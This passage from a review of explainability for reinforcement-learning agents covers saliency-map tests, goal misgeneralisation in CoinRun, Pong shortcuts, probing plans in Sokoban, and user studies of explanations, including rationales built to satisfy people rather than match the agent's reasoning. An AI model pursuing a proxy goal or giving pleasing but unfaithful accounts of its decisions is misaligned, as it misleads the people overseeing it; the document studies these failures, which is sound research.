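In a second experiment, Beylier and colleagues built versions of Pong with two balls and different rewards. They gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which an agent could reach only one of the balls. The agents mostly went for the ball with the greater salience, even when the researchers swapped the balls' colours. Some agents also gave salience to a ball that had never earned them anything. They still sometimes played that ball in the trials, a habit that the reward curve alone would not have revealed.

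This partly answers the objection, because the colour test could have contradicted the maps but didn't, and the main patterns also appeared with three other saliency methods. But the Breakout comparison is between two groups of algorithms that differ in more than their salience. A stricter test would be to recolour each object in turn and check whether the loss of reward follows that object's share of the salience. Changing the bricks' colour also can't show whether the agents use the bricks' positions, which the tunnel experiment was meant to test.

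The averages also don't explain single actions. A 60 per cent share for the bricks doesn't show that a gap in the wall made the paddle move left in a particular frame. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to define the objects in advance, and that features such as distance or speed are hard to capture with this method. For A2C and PPO, they measured salience at a layer that the actor and critic share, so some of it may relate to estimating the situation's value rather than choosing the action.

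### Testing maps grouped by purpose

All of these tests could apply to A2CR's maps, with some changes because the maps explain the Reasoner, whose input is the difference between two states. The counterpart to the edge detector is an image of which pixels changed, which would highlight a moving mushroom without any network. If the Breakout map is hardly different from that image, or from the map of a Reasoner with scrambled weights, it adds no information about purpose. The test needs frames in which several things move, such as a mushroom and an enemy, because a map is unlikely to highlight the wrong thing when only one thing has changed.

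A more revealing test would be to record a fixed set of transitions, shuffle the purpose labels among them, and train a new Reasoner until it had memorised the shuffled labels. Its four maps would probably still differ, because each label has its own output weights. Differences between the maps in a single frame are therefore not evidence that they show different purposes.

What should disappear is the agreement between separately trained Reasoners. One could train several on the real labels and several on different shuffles, and compare their maps for the same frames. Invented average correlations might look like this:

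| Maps from two Reasoners | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Same purpose | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Different purposes | 0.4 | 0.3 |

These results would mean that the maps carry information about the labels. If the two numbers were also the same for the real labels, the grouping by purpose would be meaningless.

Shuffling the labels only within certain pairs could show whether the saliency maps depend on the size of the change on the screen or on the gain. Breakout and Prospect form one pair, since both involve a large change and differ only in the gain. Self-improvement and Hovering form the other, with a small change. If the Breakout maps stay almost the same after the shuffle, they reflect only the large change and not the gain.

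Setting a region of a difference image to zero means that nothing changed there, which is a more natural input than a black patch on a game frame. But this kind of deletion can only make the image look as if less is moving, so it will tend to lower the Breakout score whichever moving object one deletes. The effect of deleting the highlighted region should therefore be compared with the effect of deleting other regions that contain the same amount of change. Testing a Hovering map would instead require pasting in movement from another frame.

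Grad-CAM's known failure is easier to fix in A2CR than in most systems. The Reasoner doesn't help choose actions, so researchers could rebuild it with a single fully connected layer, for which HiResCAM's guarantee holds, without changing the agent. If the simpler Reasoner predicts the labels as well as the old one, there is little reason to use Grad-CAM instead of HiResCAM.

To connect the maps with the agent's choices, one would restate the claim in the form Atrey and colleagues suggest: the mushroom is salient on the Breakout map, so the agent has learned to recognise mushrooms as a source of gain and therefore jumps towards them. If this is right, moving the mushroom within the level should move both the bright patch and the jump. If only the patch moves, the map describes what the Reasoner responds to rather than what the agent's jump depends on.

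One could also group the actor's saliency maps, rather than the Reasoner's, by purpose label. For each frame, one would measure the share of the actor's salience that falls on enemies, then average the shares for each label. Suppose enemies receive 30 per cent of the salience in frames labelled Prospect and 12 per cent in frames labelled Breakout. To see whether chance could explain the gap, one would shift each episode's labels by a random number of steps and recalculate the averages, many times. Shuffling the labels frame by frame would overstate the gap's statistical significance, because neighbouring frames are so alike. The comparison should include only frames with an enemy on screen, or the gap might just mean that enemies appear more often when the label is Prospect.

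## When does a label fit the behaviour and still name the wrong purpose?

A purpose label can predict every action an agent takes in training and still be wrong, because a different purpose may predict the same actions. If every mushroom in a level hangs above an enemy, "to collect the item" and "to avoid the enemy" predict jumps at the same moments. The two labels predict different actions only in a level where the mushrooms and enemies are apart.

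Training can't separate such purposes either. Let R be the reward for one purpose and R′ the reward for the other. If R and R′ are equal at every step of every training level, they produce the same returns and TD errors, so an agent trained on R learns exactly what it would have learned from R′. Its behaviour outside those levels depends on the network and the learning algorithm. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on.

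### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with CoinRun, the platform game to which Ward and colleagues later applied their definition of intention. The agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 points for touching the coin, which also ends the episode. The agent trained with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, each with the coin next to a wall at the right-hand end.

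When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The label "to get the coin" was therefore wrong, even though it had fitted the agent's behaviour throughout training.

The number of coins collected can hide this failure, because an agent that runs right will often touch the coin by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

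When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents went for it much more reliably. This is a surprisingly strong effect for such a small incentive. If an agent that ignores the coin still touches it in 55.5 per cent of those levels, it loses an average of only 0.02 × 0.445 × 10 = 0.089 points per training level, less than 1 per cent of the reward.

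*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training that only approximately maximises average reward can produce the wrong goal if the levels where the two goals require different behaviour are rare enough, because those levels then have little effect on the average. It proposes minimising the largest expected regret instead, where regret is the shortfall from what the best policy would earn. An agent that misses a reachable coin falls the full 10 points short in that level, however rare such levels are.

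In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper with a similar title, the agent found coins anywhere in the level after training with coins spread over only the rightmost 20 per cent of it.

A low test score alone doesn't show that an agent has the wrong goal, because an agent that keeps falling into lava also misses the coin. Langosco and colleagues therefore compare two kinds of explanation for a recorded path τ. One is an "agent" that pursues some reward R, and the other is a "device" d that follows a fixed rule from observations to actions:

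p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ|R) η(R) and p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ|d) η(d)

The weights η are prior probabilities. If the test reward is low but p_agt is larger than p_dev on average, the policy counts as a case of goal misgeneralisation. The researchers tested the definition on scripted paths in a 20 × 20 grid. A path to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, compared with 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route.

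The sums quickly become too large to calculate as environments grow. They also depend on an assumption about how an agent acts when it pursues R, so they don't remove the ambiguity between goals and rationality that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

### The actor and the critic can have different proxies

Langosco and colleagues next examined what the CoinRun critic had learned by comparing its values for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no detectable difference.

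Gradient maps of the value were less conclusive. They were bright on the end wall and occasionally on the coin, enemies and buzzsaws. From the maps alone, the researchers could conclude only that the wall seemed more important than the coin, which might still have mattered somewhat.

They then built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The critic's value peaked just before the wall, so an actor pursuing what the critic valued most should have stopped at the wall or returned to it. Instead, the agent kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. "To get the coin" therefore describes the reward, "to reach the wall" describes the critic, and "to move right" describes the actor. In the training levels, an agent with any of these purposes would behave in nearly the same way.

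This matters for A2CR because it calculates the gain from the critic's values. Beyond the permeable wall, the reward is zero and the value falls, so the gain is negative while the screen keeps scrolling. A2CR would probably label these steps Prospect, which is meant for preparation and dangerous exploration. But the actor would just be going right, as it had in every level.

A label can also name the right object but the wrong property of it. In another experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the researchers offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 trials (leaving out those where the red line blocked the way). A saliency map from training would presumably have highlighted the line whether the agent had learned to seek lines or yellow things.

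### The paddle that stood in for the ball

In Pong, the agent moves a paddle up and down to return a ball to an opponent controlled by the game. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues discovered a shortcut in the game while testing SCoBots, agents they had designed to be readable (*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2024). A SCoBot takes a list of the objects on the screen and their positions, then calculates relations between the objects, such as distances. A decision tree picks the action by comparing these numbers with thresholds.

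For one Pong frame, the path through the tree depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball. This is because the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues recorded 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle.

The tree describes only the SCoBot, so the researchers also tested ordinary agents that play from pixels. In one altered version of Pong, the opponent was invisible but still played, and both types of agent dropped to the level of random play. The pixel-based agents had averaged 16.4 points in the normal game, where random play scores −20.7.

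Hiding the opponent's paddle might confuse an agent just because the screen looks unfamiliar. Performance also fell in a second version, LazyEnemy, where unfamiliarity is a less likely cause because everything stays visible and the only change is that the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball. SCoBots trained without the opponent in their list of objects could play both normal Pong and the version with the invisible opponent, so the ball provides enough information to play well.

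Saliency maps of the pixel-based agents highlighted the ball and both paddles. A viewer would naturally conclude that the agent tracks the ball and aims past the opponent. Delfosse and colleagues say their results cast doubt on how faithful and detailed such maps are, but the maps may well have been faithful, since the agents did depend on the opponent's paddle. The maps didn't show how the agents used that paddle.

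A toy agent makes the problem clearer. Suppose that it moves its paddle to the height

y = w₁ × ball + w₂ × opponent

In normal play, the ball and the opponent are at almost the same height, so any two weights that add up to 1 work equally well:

| w₁ | w₂ | Bright on a gradient map | y if ball = 100, opponent = 100 | y if ball = 100, opponent = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Ball | 100 | 100 |
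| 0.5 | 0.5 | Both | 100 | 70 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | Both | 100 | 52 |

The paddle is only 16 units tall, so the last two agents would miss the ball as soon as the opponent stopped following it. A fourth agent that used the ball to decide where to stand and the opponent to decide where to aim would still return the ball, even though its map would also be bright on both. Separating the opponent from the ball therefore reveals a difference between these agents that a map with two bright objects doesn't show.

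### Easier games that agents play worse

Many of the same researchers then looked for shortcuts in other games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) built HackAtari, which contains more than 200 variations on Atari games. Like Atrey and colleagues, they change the game itself instead of the picture, in this case by overwriting values in its memory. In the LazyEnemy variation, the program keeps the opponent at the same height while the ball moves towards the agent.

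Most of the variations make a game easier, because a lower score in a harder game might reflect only the added difficulty. In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and the variation stops all the cars. About 130 people tested whether the variations were easier. Each practised one of 15 games, then played the original for 15 minutes and a variation for another 15. Scores rose in 13 games, fell slightly in Bankheist, and fell more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed.

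Agents that play from pixels did much worse. Even the most robust of them, IMPALA, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games. The SCoBots lost less than 30 per cent in nine games, but still did badly in several where the rules had changed.

These results don't show how often agents rely on shortcuts, because the researchers chose games in which most agents had already done worse. People also played the variation last, so practice may explain some of their improvement.

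Blüml and colleagues conclude that agents often pick the right actions for the wrong reasons. Their evidence is strongest in Pong, where they know what the wrong reason was. If an agent guiding a chicken fails to cross a road full of parked cars, it may have learned to time its steps by the traffic, or its network may produce useless outputs when nothing moves. The second would be a loss of skill and wouldn't reveal the agent's purpose in the normal game.

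### Removing an obstacle from the network

Researchers can also test an explanation by changing the network rather than the game. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, trained a CoinRun agent for about 2 billion steps and measured how much different objects contributed to its value function. They did this by applying integrated gradients to a hidden layer instead of to pixels.

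Let A(x) be the layer's activations for frame x, and F the part of the network that turns them into a value. The attribution is

[∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα] × A(x)

The integral averages the gradient as the activations rise from zero to their actual size. Multiplying this average by the activations gives contributions that add up to v(x) − F(0). The averaging helps when an effect levels off. For example, the value might rise one-for-one with an activation up to 1 and then stay flat. At an activation of 2, the ordinary gradient is 0, but the average gradient from 0 to 2 is 0.5. The attribution is therefore 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is the amount by which the activation raised the value.

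Hilton and colleagues grouped the attributions with a technique that finds a small number of recurring patterns. To name each pattern, they looked at the pieces of frames where it responded most. One responded to coins, one to buzzsaws, one to enemies moving left, and one to the agent or enemies moving right. Their display gave each object type its own colour, so a viewer could follow how each type raised or lowered the value during a game.

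Attribution has the same ambiguity as the coin experiment, since coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. Hilton and colleagues point out that if the value should rise by 2 percentage points there, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both would give about the same values but very different attributions.

To test their interpretation, they edited the network so that it could no longer use one of the patterns. If the vector u is the pattern's direction among the layer's channels, they multiplied the next layer's weights by

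P = I − uuᵀ/‖u‖²

This removes the part of the activations that lies along u and keeps the rest. They then ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused the failures:

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Without the buzzsaw pattern | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Without the left-moving enemy pattern | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

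Each edit mainly increased collisions with the object it was meant to hide. Failures caused by right-moving enemies also rose in the last version, perhaps because enemies can turn around. This is good evidence that the patterns helped the agent avoid those objects, since random damage is unlikely to have produced such specific failures.

The edited agent still detected some buzzsaws. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible in the game, the original agent failed 32.20 per cent of levels because of them. By that measure, the edit had only about 39 per cent of the effect of complete blindness. The network must have had other ways to detect buzzsaws, which the display didn't show.

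The attributions were for the critic's value, but the actor shares the critic's hidden layers, so the edit also changed how the agent played. Editing A2CR's Reasoner in the same way would change only its labels and maps. Testing whether a purpose is behind Mario's actions would therefore require editing the actor.

This may be difficult for Guo and colleagues' agents, because each played just one Super Mario Bros. level. Hilton and colleagues found few interpretable patterns in networks trained on few levels. Two researchers judged between 4 and 53 per cent of the patterns interpretable with 100 training levels, compared with 70 to 96 per cent with 100,000. Hilton and colleagues consider these ratings illustrative, because they were subjective and not fully blind.

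### Rewriting a plan in Sokoban

Unlike a buzzsaw, which the agent sees, a purpose concerns something that hasn't happened yet. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found representations of the future in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. A wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

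Nobody had given the agent a model of the game or a belief map. Its network has three layers with a memory and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the 8 × 8 board. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from these numbers the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Either prediction can also be "never".

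A probe computes a weighted sum of the 32 numbers for each of the five answers k, using a separate set of weights wₖ, and picks the answer with the highest sum. It has only 160 weights, so it can't do much planning itself. The probes performed far better than similar ones that received the board instead of the agent's memory. Their combined answers often formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and these routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

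An accurate probe doesn't show that the agent uses the information, so Bush and colleagues altered it. They built levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. At each square g on the short route, they added the probe's weights for "never", and at the start of the long route they added those for the appropriate direction:

g′ = g + wₖ

The intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size. The table gives the success rates over 200 levels of each type:

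| Layer | Agent's route: probe | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors used as a control also diverted the agent in about 30 per cent of cases, but results varied widely between vectors, with standard deviations of over 30 percentage points for the agent's route. The probe's vectors worked much more often, and the plans decoded afterwards also showed the new route.

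This partly answers Yau and colleagues' claim that no post-hoc method can recover an agent's intended outcomes. The value alone may not contain the route, but Bush and colleagues used this agent's hidden layers to recover where it would go and where it would push the boxes. That is close to purpose in the sense of expected future states, but it doesn't show why the agent favours those states.

### A two-part test for a purpose label

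These cases suggest two requirements for a purpose label. The label should predict what the agent does in situations where rival purposes predict something else. Changing the agent's internal representation of the purpose should also change the action in the way the label implies.

For Mario's jump, the obvious rivals to "to collect the item" are "to avoid the enemy" and a habit of jumping at that spot in the level. Three edited levels would separate them:

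| Edited level | Item | Enemy | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom at the usual spot, no enemy | Jump | No jump | Jump |
| Enemy at the usual spot, no mushroom | No jump | Jump | Jump |
| Mushroom at a new spot, no enemy | Jump | No jump | No jump |

An agent that jumps in all three probably has more than one reason. Passing such a test supports a label only over the alternatives that someone thought of. Langosco and colleagues ruled out "to reach the wall" for the CoinRun actor, but labels other than "to move right" may still fit.

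A2CR's own labels are hard to test in this way. The label "Breakout", for example, isn't specific enough to predict whether Mario will jump in an edited level. A tester would first have to turn it into a specific claim, such as that he jumps to reach the mushroom.

For the second requirement, one could train a probe on the actor's hidden layers to predict whether Mario is about to collect a mushroom, then remove the probe's direction. This should make jumps at lone mushrooms rarer without making jumps over lone enemies rarer. Removing random directions would again be the control.

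Two recent experiments show why the action has to change, and in the right direction. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) decoded maps and plans from a language model that moved around a grid. The researchers then replaced some of the model's activations with ones from runs where the agent or its goal was somewhere else. In 456 attempts, changing a single layer never changed the model's next action. The decoded information may have had no influence, or other layers may have carried enough of it to keep the action the same.

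In *ManipScope* (2026), replacing a robot policy's internal representation of the future changed the commands it sent to the joints by about 0.03 radians, or 1.7 degrees. But judging by the commands rather than the robot's actual movement, the positions were on average only 0.56 millimetres closer to the new goal relative to the old one, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.02 to 1.30, which includes zero. The experiment therefore didn't establish that the representation encoded the goal.

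A successful change to the network can also mislead. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that an added vector may activate an unintended feature, and that its effects depend heavily on the layer, the strength and the inputs. Nor does a failed change disprove a label. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that the environment partly defines an agent's goal, so the network need not contain all of it. For example, the CoinRun actor might have no representation of the end of the level, only a strong tendency to press right.

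The first kind of test can take little computing time if the game is easy to edit. HackAtari's memory changes add almost none, although someone has to find the right memory cell and think of a rival purpose. Training new agents to see where a purpose comes from takes more, at about 30 GPU-hours for each of Langosco and colleagues' runs. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents in more than 100 different ways and tested each in over 250 unfamiliar environments to find out whether the training alone predicts which goal an agent will pursue.

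Tests inside the network also need access to its weights and a good guess about what it represents. Bush and colleagues used 3,000 games to train their probes. For each type of intervention, they designed 25 levels by hand, then rotated and reflected them to get 200. Their main experiments cover one agent in one puzzle, with further evidence from other Sokoban agents and a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment would learn to plan. Guo and colleagues report neither kind of test for A2CR.

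## Do people understand agents better with these explanations?

Most people who see a purpose label or a saliency map won't edit the game or probe the network to check it. For them, an explanation is useful if it helps them predict the agent's next move or notice that the agent has learned the wrong thing. People who are satisfied with an explanation may still predict badly. Even those who predict the agent's usual moves well may miss a fault that appears only in rare situations.

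Guo and colleagues didn't run a user study of A2CR, so the evidence has to come from studies of similar explanations.

### Bars and maps in a strategy game

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson and colleagues tested reward bars and saliency maps on 124 people who had never taken an AI course. They built a small strategy game in which the agent must attack something in one of four quadrants at each decision. The agent gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points when it or its allies take damage.

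The agent had a separate network for each of six reward types: three for damage to enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities, and three for destroying them. To make the saliency maps, Anderson and colleagues changed the properties of objects instead of blurring pixels. They removed a tank, turned a friend into an enemy, a big object into a small one or a city into a fort, or changed an object's health by 30 per cent. Then they measured how much each bar changed. A bright fort on the friend-or-enemy map therefore means, fairly precisely, that the bar depends on whose side the fort is on. The drawback is that each decision produces 120 maps, five for each of 24 bars (six reward types in each of four quadrants).

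One group of participants saw only the game, and the others also saw the maps, the bars or both. For each of the same 14 decisions, participants first predicted what the agent would attack, then saw its move and any explanation, so an explanation could help only with later predictions. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions for four basic ideas, such as that the agent maximises its score, with small bonuses and deductions for details.

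The last column of this table follows from the test statistics in the paper:

| Comparison of description scores | p-value | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Both explanations or neither | 0.005 | 12% |
| Bars or no bars | 0.0123 | 5% |
| Maps or no maps | 0.0858 | 2% |

Only the group that saw both explanations did significantly better than the control group. One of the other two comparisons pools everyone who saw bars, and the other pools everyone who saw maps. Each pool includes the people who saw both, so these comparisons don't show that either explanation is enough by itself.

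### A fault that only the bars revealed

Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, pointed out that the agent expected penalties for harming allies when it shouldn't have. The bars for friendly damage were often strongly negative even for attacks on enemies, although the trained agent seemed never to attack an ally unless it had no other option. Someone who watched only the game had little chance of noticing this problem, because nothing in the agent's play looked wrong.

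Anderson and colleagues traced the fault to the learning algorithm, SARSA. It adjusts Q(s,a) towards r + γQ(s′,a′), where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next, even if that action is random. At the end of training, the agent still chose at random in a tenth of its steps. Suppose that one of the four quadrants always holds an ally and that attacking it costs 100 points. Random choices would hit the ally in 0.1 × ¼ = 2.5 per cent of steps, an average loss of 2.5 points per step. With the study's discount factor of 0.9, the future loss adds up to

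2.5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 22.5

The bar would therefore show −22.5 for damage that stops when the random actions stop. It would be faithful to the agent's choice and would also reveal a wrong prediction.

This is the closest the study came to testing whether people can detect a faulty agent. The result is encouraging, but only about one in eight people who saw bars mentioned the fault.

The benefit of the maps is less certain. Fifteen participants noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, and ten of them had seen maps. If the maps made no difference and half of the participants saw them, a split at least this favourable to the maps would occur about 15 per cent of the time. The corresponding figure for the eight who noticed the exaggerated penalties is 0.4 per cent. Both figures make the evidence for the explanations look somewhat stronger than it is, because the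 researchers chose these observations from 18 categories for being interesting.

### Better descriptions, mixed predictions

No explanation consistently improved people's predictions of the agent's next move. The results depended on the situation, and nobody's predictions got steadily better over the 14 decisions.

In four decisions, at least three-quarters of the control group were right, which left little room for an explanation to help. In two others, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group did better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Everyone who saw only bars was wrong about the same one of these two decisions, but some people with both explanations got it right by combining the bars with the map of the agent's own health. Bars seemed to help when the agent attacked an enemy fort instead of a tank that threatened an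 ally. Only 19 people predicted this choice, and 13 of them had seen bars.

In three further decisions, the control group was the most accurate and the group with both explanations was the least accurate. One person in the control group correctly predicted that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, simply because its health was lowest. Some people who saw both explanations tried to consider everything they had seen and abandoned the right answer as a result.

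The group with both explanations also needed more time. At every decision, its extra time was greater than the extra time for bars and for maps added together. It ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

The people who described the agent best were sometimes the worst at predicting its actions. Someone can describe an agent well by listing what influences its choices, but to predict an action they need to know which influence will outweigh the others in that situation. Anderson and colleagues suggest offering explanations on demand, so that people who don't need them can ignore them.

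### Choosing which moments to show

To explain an agent's individual actions, someone must choose which actions to explain. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, compared the effect of this choice with the effect of saliency maps. They trained three Pac-Man agents. One had the ordinary reward, one was rewarded only for power pills, and one had an extra penalty for getting caught by a ghost.

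The researchers recruited 133 people online and showed them short clips of each agent. Some saw random moments. Others saw moments picked by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a program that selects states where the agent's best action has a much higher Q-value than the second best, and skips states that are too similar to each other. Half of the participants also saw a green saliency map over the video, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a network's output among the units in each layer, working back to the pixels.

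Participants selected up to three objects they thought mattered most to each agent and described its strategy. They then chose which of two agents should play on their behalf, and earned a bonus if they chose the better one.

| Measure | Random clips | Random clips with maps | Selected clips | Selected clips with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for choosing objects | 1.50 | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.55 |
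| Better agent chosen | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |

Selecting the clips clearly improved people's object scores, with or without maps. Among people who saw no maps, it also improved their choice of agent, which was little better than chance when the clips were random.

The saliency maps made no significant difference to any measure, including satisfaction. They came close to significance twice, for choosing an agent from random clips (p = 0.062) and for describing strategies from selected clips (p = 0.088). But the study ran nine tests of the maps, and we would expect about one p-value below 0.1 by chance.

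The better descriptions also came mainly from people who wrote that the agent paid attention to the area around Pac-Man. That is where the maps were bright, so a higher score may only mean that people had read the maps. Huber and colleagues accept that no ground truth exists for an agent's reasoning. They also checked the maps and found that they depended on what the network had learned but hardly on which action they were meant to explain, so such a map can't help anyone understand why Pac-Man went left instead of right.

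### Bars instead of maps

Septon, Huber and colleagues (*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2022) repeated the experiment with reward bars instead of maps. After excluding careless participants, they had 127 people for a highway driving game and 159 for Pac-Man. For each pair of reward types, such as driving fast and staying in the right-hand lane, participants judged which one the agent prioritised or whether it was indifferent.

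The bars increased the share of correct answers in both games, whether the moments were random or selected. Selected moments helped only in Pac-Man, and only when people had no bars. Combining bars with selected moments was no better overall than combining them with random ones, but it may have helped when an agent's priorities were close in value. For example, one driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People with bars judged its priorities correctly 55 per cent of the time with selected moments and 44 per cent with random ones. Without bars, they were correct 26 per cent of the time with selected moments and 18 per cent with random ones.

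This is stronger evidence for bars than Huber and colleagues found for maps, but the task suited the bars unusually well because, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge, the questions were about the same reward types shown in the chart. In Pac-Man, the researchers also determined the correct answers by observing each agent's actions and its Q-values, which are the source of the bars. Someone could therefore score well by reading off the tallest bar, without being able to predict what the agent would do.

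Participants who were shown bars saw still images, while the others saw videos, so the groups differed in format as well as explanation. The agents used Hybrid Reward Architecture, whose bars can mispredict the rewards that follow.

People's confidence and satisfaction were a poor guide to how well they understood the agents. In the highway game, the groups didn't differ on either measure, although people who saw the bars gave more correct answers. In Pac-Man, people liked the bars and the selected clips about equally, even though the bars led to much better answers.

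### Reasons that sound human

If an explanation can satisfy people without helping them understand the agent, then explanations designed mainly to satisfy need particular care. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) proposed explaining an agent's action with the reasons a human would have given for doing the same thing. They acknowledge that these reasons need not reflect how the agent decided.

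One study used Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. Twelve players thought aloud while playing, and the researchers turned their 225 comments into a grammar, a set of rules for which sentences fit which situations. A translation network then learned to turn the state, the action and the next state into a sentence. Between 69 and 80 per cent of its sentences matched the correct rule, compared with at most 20 per cent for a baseline that always used the most common rule. But the network received no information about the agent's values, and its accuracy measures only agreement with the grammar.

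Fifty-three people then watched three robots that behaved identically. One gave human-sounding reasons, one announced its action ("I will move right"), and one displayed the utility values behind its choices. People found the reasons most satisfying and the utility values least satisfying. One participant said that the first robot "felt like a friend rather than a robot". Since the robots' behavior was the same, the difference came from the explanations alone.

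In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) collected more than 2,000 spoken explanations from 60 people playing Frogger. They trained one network to generate explanations from a 7 × 7 window around the frog and another to generate them from the whole board. In the first of two studies, 128 people rated the networks' explanations on how human they seemed, how well they justified the action, how much confidence they inspired, and whether they helped explain the agent's behaviour. The raters scored both networks' explanations above randomly chosen human ones and below the best human ones.

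However, human players chose the actions in the videos, so the ratings of how well a sentence explained "the agent" can't be evidence that it matched an agent's reasons.

In the second study, 65 people compared the two networks. Of these, 48 had more confidence in the agent with the whole-board version and 15 with the other. Participants thought the whole-board version showed more long-term planning, but the versions differed in what the sentence-writing network received. Ehsan and colleagues had found that a Q-learning agent could play Frogger well with only a limited view of the board. If that agent had made the moves, the preferred whole-board version could have explained one of them by citing a truck that was not in the agent's input.

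A large language model could write more fluent reasons than these networks do, perhaps from only a video of the game. But fluency adds no evidence about the agent, so these reasons would need the same tests as any other purpose label.

### Training a map to look right

The explanation can also be part of the agent and still learn to please people. Ji, Li and colleagues, in *Learning to Explain*, a paper from 2025, describe Concept-PPO, an agent that learns to play and to produce human-like maps at the same time. It divides the frame into patches, tries to mask out the irrelevant ones, and links the rest to concepts such as "player" or "ball". A separate network, trained on frames that people had annotated, supplies the correct map. The training loss is

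L = L_rl + ψL_expl

where L_rl is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, L_expl grows as the agent's map departs from the supplied one, and ψ sets how much this matters.

The concepts do affect the choice of action. In the last step, the score of action i is

Σ_c γ_c β_{c,i}

Here γ_c is the average attention that the patches give to concept c, and β_{c,i} is how strongly that concept favours action i. Ji and colleagues prove that lowering γ_c never brings the agent's action probabilities closer to those that concept c alone would produce. They therefore regard the weights γ_c as a faithful explanation.

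But viewers see coloured patches rather than these averages, which don't record where each patch is. Suppose a Pong frame has 336 patches and the ball fills one. If the map matched the human annotation perfectly, γ for the ball would be 1/336 whether the ball was at the top or the bottom of the screen. The action probabilities would be the same in both cases, so the agent couldn't follow the ball. Yet Concept-PPO averaged 20.2 points in Pong, almost as many as an ordinary agent. If the formula is complete, the ball's position must affect the action through small differences between the map and the annotation, which a viewer would hardly notice.

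The masking step also starts by mixing information from all over the frame into each patch, so a patch labelled "ball" may contain the position of the opponent's paddle. An agent's map could therefore highlight the ball even if the agent relies on the paddle, the shortcut that Delfosse and colleagues discovered.

Ji and colleagues asked 30 people which objects they considered important in three games, and which ones the agent seemed to focus on. In Pong and Space Invaders, the majority's answers to the two questions were identical. In BattleZone, 75 per cent thought the cross hair was important, but only 20 per cent saw the agent focus on it. The cross hair wasn't among the concepts the agent had learned to highlight, so the map reflected the annotators' opinion of what mattered.

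In every game, more than 70 per cent of participants preferred Concept-PPO's explanations to those of three other methods. They were told to judge whether the highlighted regions matched their own opinion and were linked to predefined concepts, which is what the method is trained to achieve. Nobody had to predict a move or find a fault. Agreement with people would be more informative if the agent had not been trained for it, because its explanations could then have differed from people's opinions.

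### Measuring undue trust

An explanation that matches people's expectations may make them trust an agent too much. Huber and colleagues aimed to measure appropriate trust, meaning trust that fits what a system can do, by asking people to choose the better of two agents. Someone can choose correctly and still trust that agent too much, because the better agent may still be bad. Huber and colleagues also cite earlier work with more direct evidence that well-chosen clips help people decide when to trust an agent and where it needs more training.

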